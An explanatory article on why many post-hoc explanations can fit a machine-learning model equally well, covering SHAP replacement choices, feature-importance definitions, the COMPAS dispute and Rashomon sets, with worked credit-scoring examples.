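# Choosing Among Many Explanations of a Model, and the Case for Interpretable Models

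## What is the difference between explaining a model and building one that can be read?

A machine-learning model is a procedure that a computer derives from past examples and that turns a description of a case into a prediction. Lenders use such models to score loan applicants, doctors use them to estimate a patient's risk, and American courts consult them on bail and parole. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning people cannot follow how they reach a prediction. Someone who wants to know why a black box turned down a loan has two options. They can keep the model and fit an account of its behaviour afterwards, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. Or they can replace it with an inherently interpretable model, which its builders constrained so that people can read its actual computation, or a stated part of it.

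Many post-hoc explanations usually fit a complex model's behaviour about equally well, so whoever explains the model has to pick one, and may unknowingly pick the one they expected. Researchers disagree about whether readable models avoid this problem, and about what drawbacks they have.

### One loan, two models

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the main American consumer credit score, gave researchers the credit records of about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit lines and challenged them to predict who would repay. According to one entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), FICO wanted explanations of the whole model as well as of single decisions. Each record holds 23 *features*, numbers such as the average age of the applicant's accounts, and a *label* showing whether the applicant fell 90 days or more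 behind on payments. *Training* means searching for the model that best reproduces the labels from the features, usually with a penalty for complexity because a flexible model can memorise chance patterns in its training data. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, call this failure "the bane of any model fitting method". Because of this risk, analysts measure *error* as the share of wrong predictions on applicants they kept out of training.

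A bank might train a random forest on these records. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the prediction, and each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) reports that a forest of 100 trees got 73.1 percent of the FICO outcomes right in tests. Guessing would get about half right, because good and bad outcomes are about equally common in the data. A person can follow one small tree but not 100 at once.

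Even a simple model is a black box if its owner keeps it secret, according to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). FICO builds credit models with logistic regression, which relies on a weighted sum of features, and gives interpretability as a reason, according to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). But this interpretability doesn't help an applicant who never sees the weights.

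For comparison, here is a readable model of the same data. Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, had an algorithm learn a set of approval rules and then rounded the thresholds. The model approves anyone who passes either rule:

- Card debt is at most 60 percent of the credit limit, more than 85 percent of credit accounts have never been late, the accounts are on average more than 48 months old, and there were no late payments in the last 12 months.
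- Card debt is at most 40 percent of the credit limit, and there were no credit inquiries in the last 24 months.

That is the whole model, and it matches 71 percent of the repayment outcomes in the data that produced it. On applicants kept out of training, the rule sets in *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets* averaged 71.7 percent, so choosing rules over the forest would mean about 14 more mistakes per thousand applicants. FICO gave first place in its challenge to a similar rule set from IBM, with two rules of three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) puts its accuracy at 72 percent, against about 74 for the best model of any kind. The judges tested readability by showing data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions and asking them to work out what the model would predict. The accuracy gap is not fixed, since *A Holistic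 Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports 73.8 percent, give or take two points, for a readable model of a different design.

A short rule is readable only if its features are. Hind and colleagues dropped one of FICO's features, an external risk estimate much like a credit score, because it made the explanations more opaque. "Approve if the outside score is high" is a very short rule, but the reader still can't see how the score was calculated.

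Suppose an applicant, Dana, owes $5,500 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000, or 55 percent of the limit. Nine in ten of her accounts have never been late, and none was late in the past year. Her accounts are 40 months old on average, and she last applied for credit 30 months ago. She fails the first rule because of the age of her accounts and the second because of her debt, so the rule set rejects her application, and she can check that result by hand.

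### What post-hoc methods offer

Suppose the bank uses the forest instead, and the forest also rejects Dana. The crudest way to explain the forest is with a *surrogate model*. The bank trains a small tree or rule set to imitate the forest's outputs, rather than to predict actual repayment, and reads that model instead of the forest. A surrogate can cover all applicants at once, which suits a regulator who wants to check the whole lending policy.

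LIME builds a surrogate model for a single decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many variations on one case, run the black box on each, weight the results by how close each variation is to the original, and fit a linear model with only a few features. Dana would get a short list of features with positive and negative weights, valid for cases close to hers and perhaps for no others. The analyst decides how quickly a variation's weight falls with its distance from the original case and how many features the list may include.

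SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides a prediction among the features. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how much each one moves the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order. Suppose the forest's average approval chance across applicants is 50 percent, Dana's is 20 percent, and only two features matter. If her debt is revealed first, the estimate drops to 40, and her account age then lowers it to 20. If her account age is revealed first, the estimate drops to 45, and her debt then lowers it to 20. Debt lowers the estimate by 10 points in one order and 25 in the other, so its SHAP value is the average, minus 17.5. Account age gets minus 12.5, and together they account for the 30 points between Dana and the average.

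Gradient methods need a model whose output varies smoothly, such as a neural network, so they would not work on a forest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of an image classifier's score with respect to every pixel. This produces a *saliency map*, which is brightest at the pixels where a small change would move the score most. For a neural network that scores loans, the same calculation would show how much the score would change with one more point of debt. Gradients, LIME and SHAP are all forms of *feature attribution* because each scores every input's contribution to the output.

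A *counterfactual explanation* tells the applicant what change would have altered the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a lender who refuses someone earning £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. The lender need not disclose anything about how the model works. But several counterfactuals can hold at once, as Wachter and colleagues accept. Under the two-rule model, Dana would have got the loan if her accounts had averaged 49 months, or if she had owed $4,000. If the bank mentions only one of these, its choice determines whether it is advising her to wait nine months or to pay off $1,500 of debt.

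Other researchers study the network's internal parts. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a way to show which patterns in an image activate a given component at any layer. It also covered up parts of the image to see which ones the classifier's output depended on. This type of work, now usually called mechanistic interpretability, examines the computation itself, while the other methods mostly relate inputs to outputs.

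### An explanation can fit, or convince, and still be wrong

Suppose the forest has no access to dates of birth. Young people tend to have new accounts, though, so a surrogate with the single rule "deny anyone under 30" might agree with the forest on a large share of applicants. The surrogate would have high *fidelity*, the rate at which its predictions match the model's outputs, but no *faithfulness*, which is how well it describes what the model actually computes. Rudin argues that the same kind of mistake was made in a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which correlate with race,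 so the surrogate alone could not show whether COMPAS itself depended on race.

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A bank could train a text generator on its loan officers' past letters, and the generator would write Dana a sensible letter about her short credit history regardless of what the forest had computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use such a generator to show plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness. They also warn against mistaking useful explanations for faithful ones. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the explanations that look better and so make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflects how the model works. A printout of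 all hundred trees, by contrast, would be completely faithful to the forest but would not convince anyone.

Fidelity is easy to measure by counting agreements, and plausibility is nearly as easy to measure by asking people. Faithfulness is harder to measure because a model's computations don't directly show why it produced an output. Researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models, and it treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any simplified explanation will ever be faithful everywhere, since simplifying discards information, and they want researchers to measure degrees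 of faithfulness instead.

### Explaining the model is not explaining the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation only describes the model. Suppose Dana's card issuer raises her limit from $10,000 to $13,750 without her asking. Her $5,500 debt is now 40 percent of the limit, so she passes the second rule and the model approves her, although she owes the same amount as before. "Your debt ratio was too high" correctly explained the refusal but was a poor guide to whether she can repay. Lipton points out that people exploit this by requesting higher credit lines without changing their spending.

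Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had concluded from the model that asthma itself lowers the risk and sent these patients home, it would have withheld the treatment that was protecting them.

Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. Arya and colleagues use "explainable" and "interpretable" more or less interchangeably. Rudin uses "explainable" for a black box plus a second model meant to explain it, and "interpretable" for a model people can read. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) say that interpretability concerns a model's structure, while explainability concerns how that structure maps onto knowledge of the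 field.

### How the debate began

The worry about rival explanations is older than the post-hoc methods. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) described two cultures among people who analyse data. Most statisticians assumed a simple formula for how nature produced the data and drew conclusions from its coefficients. A small minority treated nature's mechanism as unknown and judged models by predictive accuracy alone. Breiman sided with the minority, partly because several formulas often fit the data about equally well. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to build a linear equation from five of them, and many of those equations may come within one percent of the lowest error while making different variables look important. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting points. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with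 about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. Later researchers formalised the idea as the Rashomon set, which contains all the near-best models in a class.

Breiman also believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". The inventors of LIME and SHAP set out to do roughly that some fifteen years later.

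Lipton, writing in the middle of that wave, complained that nobody had said what "interpretability" meant. He distinguished transparency, an understanding of how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, and doubted that simple types of model are always transparent. He also warned that people who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce misleading ones. In *Stop Explaining* (2019), Rudin went further and urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Jacovi and Goldberg answered that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" itself needs checking. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin used Breiman's first point against his second, arguing that if many different models predict equally well, some of them are likely to be simple.

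On what grounds should people choose among several explanations that fit a black box equally well? Can they avoid the choice by building models they can read?

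## Why do many different explanations fit the same model?

Even if the bank never changes its trained model, analysts can produce several different explanations of it that all meet the same standard. Researchers call this *explanation multiplicity*. It happens partly because features overlap, so one can stand in for another, and partly because analysts have to decide what "important" means, what to put in place of a missing feature, and how far from the case to look.

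### Two features that always agree

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has ever missed a payment and whether a collection agency has ever called them. In these records, the agency called everyone who missed a payment and nobody else. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, half the applicants are (1,1) and half are (0,0). The lender's model outputs the first feature, so it flags anyone who missed a payment and ignores the calls.

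A surrogate that flags anyone who got a call agrees with the model on every applicant, so its fidelity is 100 percent, but it is unfaithful because the model does not use calls. Collecting more applicants of the same kind would not expose the mistake, since the surrogate and the model differ only on (0,1) and (1,0), which never occur. The explanation lacks *identifiability*, meaning that matching the model's outputs is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

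The same overlap affects SHAP. SHAP reveals features one at a time, so it needs a value for each feature still hidden. *Independent replacement* draws that value from all applicants, regardless of the revealed values. *Conditional replacement* draws it only from applicants who share the revealed values. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this two-feature model to compare the two options.

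Take an applicant at (1,1). The model outputs 1 and its average output is 0.5, so the two scores must add up to 0.5.

| Replacement and feature | Change if missed payment comes first | Change if call comes first | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, missed payment | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent, call | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional, missed payment | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Conditional, call | 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |

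If the missed payment comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 under either option, and the call adds nothing. The options differ when the call comes first. Under independent replacement, the chance of a missed payment is still one half, so the expected output stays at 0.5 until the missed payment raises it to 1. Under conditional replacement, a call implies a missed payment, so the call raises the expected output to 1 and the missed payment adds nothing.

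Both sets of scores are correct, but they answer different questions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the independent scores measure how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to another value. The conditional scores measure how the expected prediction changes once someone observes the feature. Forcing the call to 0 would not change this model's output, but observing the call tells you exactly what the output will be.

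Researchers have argued for years about which question SHAP should address. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement and approximated it with independent replacement, which was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think independent replacement should have been the definition, because conditional replacement gives credit to a feature the model ignores. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional replacement for risk management because independent replacement tests the model on cases that never arise. In the example, it runs the model on someone who got a collection call without missing a payment. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional replacement requires the analyst to first model how the features relate to one another.

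*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application, and reports that different options worked better for credit risk and for biological discovery. That seems right, but usage still varies. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional replacement standard, while *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls independent replacement widely used. A reader who sees only "SHAP value: 0.25" can't tell which kind of replacement the analyst used.

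Independent replacement has the advantage of identifying the feature the model uses, but it does so only through the model's outputs on impossible applicants. For example, a model that outputs the missed payment, one that outputs the call, and one that outputs the average of the two all agree on every real applicant. Independent replacement gives them scores of (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), while conditional replacement gives all three (0.25, 0.25). Günther and colleagues prove a broader version for a class of step-shaped models. When two features are always equal, the recipient learns nothing from independent SHAP scores for one case about the model's predictions on other real cases, beyond what they could learn from the prediction itself. The difference between the models would still matter if the agency stopped calling people, because the model that relies on calls would then stop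 flagging anyone.

### What "important" can mean

Analysts also disagree because they use one word for several properties. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate them by asking what would make a feature *irrelevant*. Suppose that, in the lender's data, exactly the applicants with a missed payment and a call go on to default. Their definitions then give these verdicts:

| A feature is irrelevant if | Missed payment | Call |
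|---|---|---|
| changing it alone never changes the model's output | relevant | irrelevant |
| on its own it carries no information about default | relevant | relevant |
| it tells nothing new to someone who knows the other feature | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| the best possible model without it makes no more errors | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| changing it in the world would not affect default | unknown | unknown |

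So an analyst can truthfully report that only missed payments matter, that both features matter, or that neither does. The last row stays unknown because the two features never vary separately in the data, and a better explanation of the model would not fill it in. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it don't show that the world works the way the model does.

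Some popular scores don't match any single row. The importance measure built into random forests credits a feature whenever splitting a tree on it separates the outcomes better. If two features are identical, both can get credit, in proportions that depend on how the software breaks ties. Raskutti and colleagues also warn that a SHAP score of zero doesn't prove a feature irrelevant, because the feature may raise the output in some combinations and lower it in others. They advise against ranking methods unless the methods are meant to measure the same kind of relevance.

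### The dispute over COMPAS

Overlapping features and mixed-up questions both contributed to the dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending using more than 130 factors. ProPublica's regression on the COMPAS scores included race, age and criminal history. Race still made a difference after the regression accounted for age and criminal history, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

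Rudin objects that the regression describes COMPAS's outputs, not how it computes them. Race is correlated with the other factors, and ProPublica's model was linear, whereas COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. To see why linearity matters, suppose a tool looks only at age and gives 10 points at age 20, 4 points at 30 and 4 points at 40. Half of group A is 20 and half is 40, while everyone in group B is 30. A linear regression on age and group fits these scores perfectly: start from 13, subtract 0.3 for each year of age, and add 3 for members of group A. The regression has a three-point penalty for group A, although the tool doesn't use group membership. The penalty compensates for the bend in the age curve, which a straight line can't fit. For a 30-year-old from group A, the regression would predict 7 points and the tool would give 4, but the data contain no such person to reveal the error.

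Rudin would therefore call such a regression a "summary of predictions" or a "trend" instead of an explanation. The objection doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race. To test that directly, someone would have to run the tool twice on the same person with only the race changed, or read the formula. Outsiders can't do either because the owner keeps the tool secret.

ProPublica also compared error rates and found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk more often than white defendants. Anyone can check this using the tool's ratings, the later outcomes and the defendants' race. The finding doesn't depend on ProPublica's regression, and it would hold even if the owner published a formula with no race term. It therefore can't show whether race is an input.

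The finding depends on other choices. The analyst has to pick a cut-off for "higher risk" and accept recorded arrests as the outcome, though not everyone who reoffends is arrested. Calling the gap unfair also requires a standard of fairness. The relevant one here is *equalized odds*, which Raskutti and colleagues define as requiring that the prediction be independent of group among people with the same true outcome. Demographic parity instead requires equal rates of high-risk ratings across groups, regardless of outcome. Counterfactual fairness requires that the prediction stay the same if the person's race were changed. Raskutti and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a model cannot in general satisfy several such standards at once, so critics and defenders of a tool can each support their case with a correct calculation.

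### What the case is compared with

A feature's contribution to an output depends on the alternative value it is compared with, called the *baseline*. In the two-feature model, the missed payment contributes 1 when the baseline is an applicant with a clean record, 0.5 when it is the average applicant, and 0 when it is another applicant who missed a payment.

An average baseline also makes scores depend on the other cases in the data. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example from *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) in which a model adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. In the case being explained, both equal 2. If the first feature equals 2 in 90 percent of cases, its average is 1.9 and its score is 0.1. If the second equals 2 in only 20 percent of cases, its average is 1.2 and its score is 0.8. The model adds both features in the same way, but the second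 gets eight times the credit. *The many Shapley values* treats this as a defect. Janzing and colleagues reply that the unusual value explains more of why this case differs from the average. That is right if the question is about the difference, but the scores would mislead someone who wants to know how the model weighs its inputs.

Neural networks often take images as input, and an "average" image makes little sense. *Integrated Gradients*, a 2017 method, moves in a straight line from a baseline to the actual image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by each pixel's difference from the baseline. Analysts often use an all-black image as the baseline. A black pixel then matches the baseline, so it always scores zero, even if the network relies on a dark patch in an X-ray.

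### How far from the case to look

Suppose a lender's score rises by one point for each month of average account age up to 48 months, then stays flat. For an applicant whose accounts average 60 months, the plain gradient is 0, because one month more or less would not change the score. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random variations in the input. If account age varies with a standard deviation of 12 months, about 16 percent of the variations fall below 48 months, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16 points per month. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero months attributes all 48 points to account age, an average of 0.8 points per month over the 60 months. All three numbers are correct, but they describe the score over different ranges of account age.

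*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that this pattern holds for eight common methods, including LIME, the sampling version of SHAP, and the three gradient methods above. Each amounts to generating variations on the case and choosing the linear model with the smallest average loss, a measure of how badly it imitates the black box on those variations. The methods differ only in the loss and in the *neighbourhood*, meaning how they generate and weight the variations. LIME and SHAP switch features on and off and compare outputs. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad add random noise, Integrated Gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero, and all three compare slopes. A few popular methods, such as Grad-CAM for images, don't fit this scheme.

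Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the gap between the black box and the best linear model of it. If the black box is far from linear, every linear explanation will be badly wrong somewhere. So we have to choose a neighbourhood before we can ask which explanation is best.

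To narrow the choice, Han and colleagues propose that a method should at least recover the black box when the black box is itself linear. For continuous features, plain gradients and SmoothGrad pass this test, while LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients in their usual forms do not. If a feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 3, plain gradients return 2 and the three that fail return 6, the weight times the value. The test sensibly excludes some methods, but several remain, and the user must still choose the neighbourhood. It also concerns agreement between outputs, so if the variations included only realistic applicants, it would not separate the model that uses missed payments from the one that uses calls.

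Testing the explanations doesn't spare the analyst from having to choose either. Han and colleagues trained neural networks on the FICO credit data and on World Health Organization life-expectancy data, and explained 100 predictions for each. They then altered the features that each method had ranked least important, because changing the features a good method ranks low should hardly affect the output. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the researchers set those features to zero, and plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise. Each method did best on the kind of change it was built around, so the analyst's choice of test largely determines which method does best. Other researchers who compare methods on real models also find that the methods often disagree.

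### What attribution scores cannot settle

People who receive an attribution usually want to know what would happen if a feature changed. In the earlier example, Dana's account age had a SHAP value of minus 12.5 points, and she might infer that an older account would help her. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that she can't infer this from the score alone.

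Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would have got on its own. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around the case and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user asks about. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in the specified way near the case and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

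Suppose someone uses the score to test whether the model's output rises or falls with the feature. The test has a worst-case success rate on rising models and another on falling models. The theorem shows that these two rates can't add up to more than 100 percent, which is the total for a coin toss.

In a model with a single feature, completeness requires the feature's score to equal the output minus the average output. If an applicant's approval chance is 60 percent and the average is 50 percent, the score is plus 10 points whether the curve is rising or falling at that applicant. Someone can reverse the slope near the applicant and adjust the curve far away to keep the average the same. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

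The proof concerns the worst case, and explanation methods might do better on trained models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well the methods predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of all zeros generally did worse than one made of each feature's minimum. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

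People use SHAP scores to predict the effect of a change, though the scores were arguably meant only to divide up a difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results.

The theorem leaves several options open. Attribution works for linear models, and gradients reliably show the effect of a small enough change. For larger changes, the user can query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90 percent of models that are sensitive to a group of ten features, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method suits narrow questions. For Dana, the bank could run the forest again with older accounts.

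Günther and colleagues extend the negative results beyond SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the original prediction left open. Whether it does depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. If Dana knows only that the bank uses a decision tree of some unknown depth, her SHAP scores are not informative. A deep enough tree could give her the same scores while making any predictions for any finite set of other applicants. If she knows the maximum depth, the scores become informative, because a shallow tree has only a limited number of distinct outputs.

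Similar results hold for other methods. A gradient is informative only if the slope can't change too suddenly. A counterfactual that gives some change that would have won approval shows the model's decision at only one point, so approval at 49 months doesn't guarantee approval at 50. The *closest* such change tells us more, because every smaller change must leave the decision the same, but Günther and colleagues note that practical search methods don't guarantee finding it. Collecting more explanations doesn't help if their number is finite and the model can be arbitrarily complex.

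This standard is demanding because it counts only conclusions that are certain. Günther and colleagues accept that someone debugging a model can use an explanation as a hint and then check it. Their results cover only tables of data, not text or language models. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest that whoever provides an explanation should also state a limit on the model's complexity, such as a maximum tree depth or a bound on how fast its output can change. They conjecture that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for every case only if it is already simple.

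## Why do equally accurate models give different reasons?

So far, analysts have explained a single model of the bank's in different ways. But the bank first had to choose that model, and other models might have predicted repayment just as well for different reasons.

### Four rules that predict about equally well

Go back to the lender that records missed payments and collection calls, and suppose that the two no longer match perfectly. Half of its 1,000 past applicants defaulted:

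| Record | Applicants | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and call | 450 | 425 |
| Missed payment only | 50 | 27 |
| Call only | 50 | 23 |
| Neither | 450 | 25 |

A rule that flags everyone with a missed payment gets 96 applicants wrong, or 9.6 percent. No other rule based on these two features does better, but flagging everyone with a call gets only 104 wrong. Flagging everyone with either mark gets 100 wrong, as does flagging only people with both. The missed-payment rule and the call rule disagree about 100 applicants, and the missed-payment rule is right about 54 of them. If the two rules were equally good in the long run, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The lender therefore has almost no reason in its data to prefer one of these two rules over the other.

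The *Rashomon set* collects all such models. For a class of models F, a measure of error or loss L, a best model f\* and a tolerance ε, it is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε}

Here F contains the 16 possible rules that use two yes-or-no features. If ε is one percentage point, the set contains the four rules above. If ε is 0.3 points, only the missed-payment rule is left. So the amount of disagreement depends partly on the tolerance and the class of models, and the analyst chooses both.

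### How much does a good model need a feature?

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose describing the whole Rashomon set instead of one model. To measure a model's *reliance* on a feature, the analyst randomly shuffles the feature's values among applicants and divides the model's loss after shuffling by its loss before. A reliance of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the loss, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models in the set.

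For the lender's four rules, the calculation gives:

| Rule flags applicants with | Error | Reliance on missed payments | Reliance on calls | Reliance on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a missed payment | 9.6% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| a call | 10.4% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| either | 10.0% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| both | 10.0% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

If the lender scrambles missed payments, the missed-payment rule does no better than chance. Its error rises from 9.6 to 50 percent, so its reliance on missed payments is 5.2. The call rule doesn't use missed payments, so its reliance on them is 1. The range for missed payments is therefore wide, from 1 to 5.2. Some good rules depend heavily on missed payments, but a rule doesn't have to use them to be good.

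The range in the last column comes from scrambling both features together, so that each applicant gets another person's whole record. It is narrow and high, from 4.8 to 5.2. Every good rule in the class relies on some record of payment trouble, so the lender should measure it accurately. A range close to 1 would mean the lender could drop the feature with little loss of accuracy, whichever good model it later chose.

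Overlapping features tend to make the ranges wide, so Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which scrambles missed payments only among people with the same call record. This version measures the information that missed payments add beyond the call record, and it lowers the top of the range from 5.2 to 1.9.

### What could COMPAS depend on?

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting reoffending. They took as given that race was not an explicit input and asked how far COMPAS might depend on race and sex through variables that stand in for them. Using data on 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they built models to predict the COMPAS violence score rather than who would reoffend. The models used age, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony, race and sex. The Rashomon set contained every model in a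 flexible class whose squared error was within about 10 percent of a reference model's.

Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, so scrambling them would raise a good model's error by at most 56 percent. For age, priors and felony charge, the range was 1.77 to 3.61. Allowing for sampling error widened the ranges to 1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score, and possibly none, and that they matter less than the other three variables.

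This claim is better supported than ProPublica's, which rested on a single type of regression. It still assumes that some good model in the class depends on race and sex as much as COMPAS depends on them or their unmeasured stand-ins, which outsiders can't check. Fisher and colleagues tested a similar assumption on simulated data by using linear models to study a curved relationship. The ranges contained the right answer when the curve was moderate but missed it too often when the curve was strong. The COMPAS result also depends on which variables count as legitimate. Police arrest some groups disproportionately, so a count of prior offences can stand in for race, yet the method attributes its influence to the legitimate variables.

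### Retraining changes the reasons

Fisher and colleagues could calculate these ranges for fairly simple classes of models but left neural networks as an open problem. Researchers usually train many networks and compare them. This only samples the Rashomon set, so the full set may contain larger disagreements than they find.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training. All of them scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on a test of judging how similar two sentences are. But the correlation between their outputs and the share of women in various occupations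 ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. An auditor might therefore report a mild or a strong gender association, depending on which version they looked at.

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) compared models' explanations on two credit datasets and one car insurance dataset. For each dataset, they retrained their best design 100 times with different seeds. They also trained 1,224 models of various designs and kept the 36 that scored highest. They calculated Shapley values, the scores behind SHAP, for 1,000 people under every model. The table shows how often two models from the same group gave a person conflicting explanations.

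| Conflict between two models | Credit card | Consumer credit | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three reasons differ, same design | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| Top three reasons differ, various designs | 79% | 60% | 77% |
| A top-five reason changes direction, same design | 9% | 10% | 0.6% |
| A top-five reason changes direction, various designs | 55% | 29% | 24% |

The first two rows are a strict test, because two models count as disagreeing even if they only swap a third and fourth reason that were nearly tied. A change of direction is more troubling, because one model counts a feature against the applicant and another counts it in their favour. These figures use a sample of other applicants as the baseline. When Brunet and colleagues used the average applicant instead, most of the rates were higher.

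Overlapping features help explain the reversals. Suppose a linear model adds up points against an applicant for a missed payment and a collection call, and the two always occur together. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 3 and minus 1 all give the same total, but the last pair makes a collection call count in the applicant's favour. Brunet and colleagues prove for one kind of linear model that the more strongly a feature is correlated with another, the more its weight can vary for the same loss of accuracy.

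A bank could not have reliably found the unstable explanations in these datasets by checking where its models disagree about the prediction. On the credit card and insurance data, uncertainty about a person's prediction had almost no correlation with agreement about their explanation. On the consumer credit data, the correlation was weak to moderate.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied the sources of randomness in training separately. On three tabular and two image datasets, they trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in which units the training procedure temporarily switched off. Changing the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy (a smaller Rashomon set), but those networks disagreed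 more in their predictions. On the tabular data, their most important features also generally overlapped the least, even when they predicted the same class. So a larger Rashomon set doesn't necessarily contain more varied explanations.

The reasons also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same prediction, across 24 datasets. In 35.4 percent of them, the SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Tree-based models mostly agreed with each other and agreed much less with linear models. In one example, both types rated a defendant high-risk, but the main reason was prior convictions in the tree-based model and age in the linear model.

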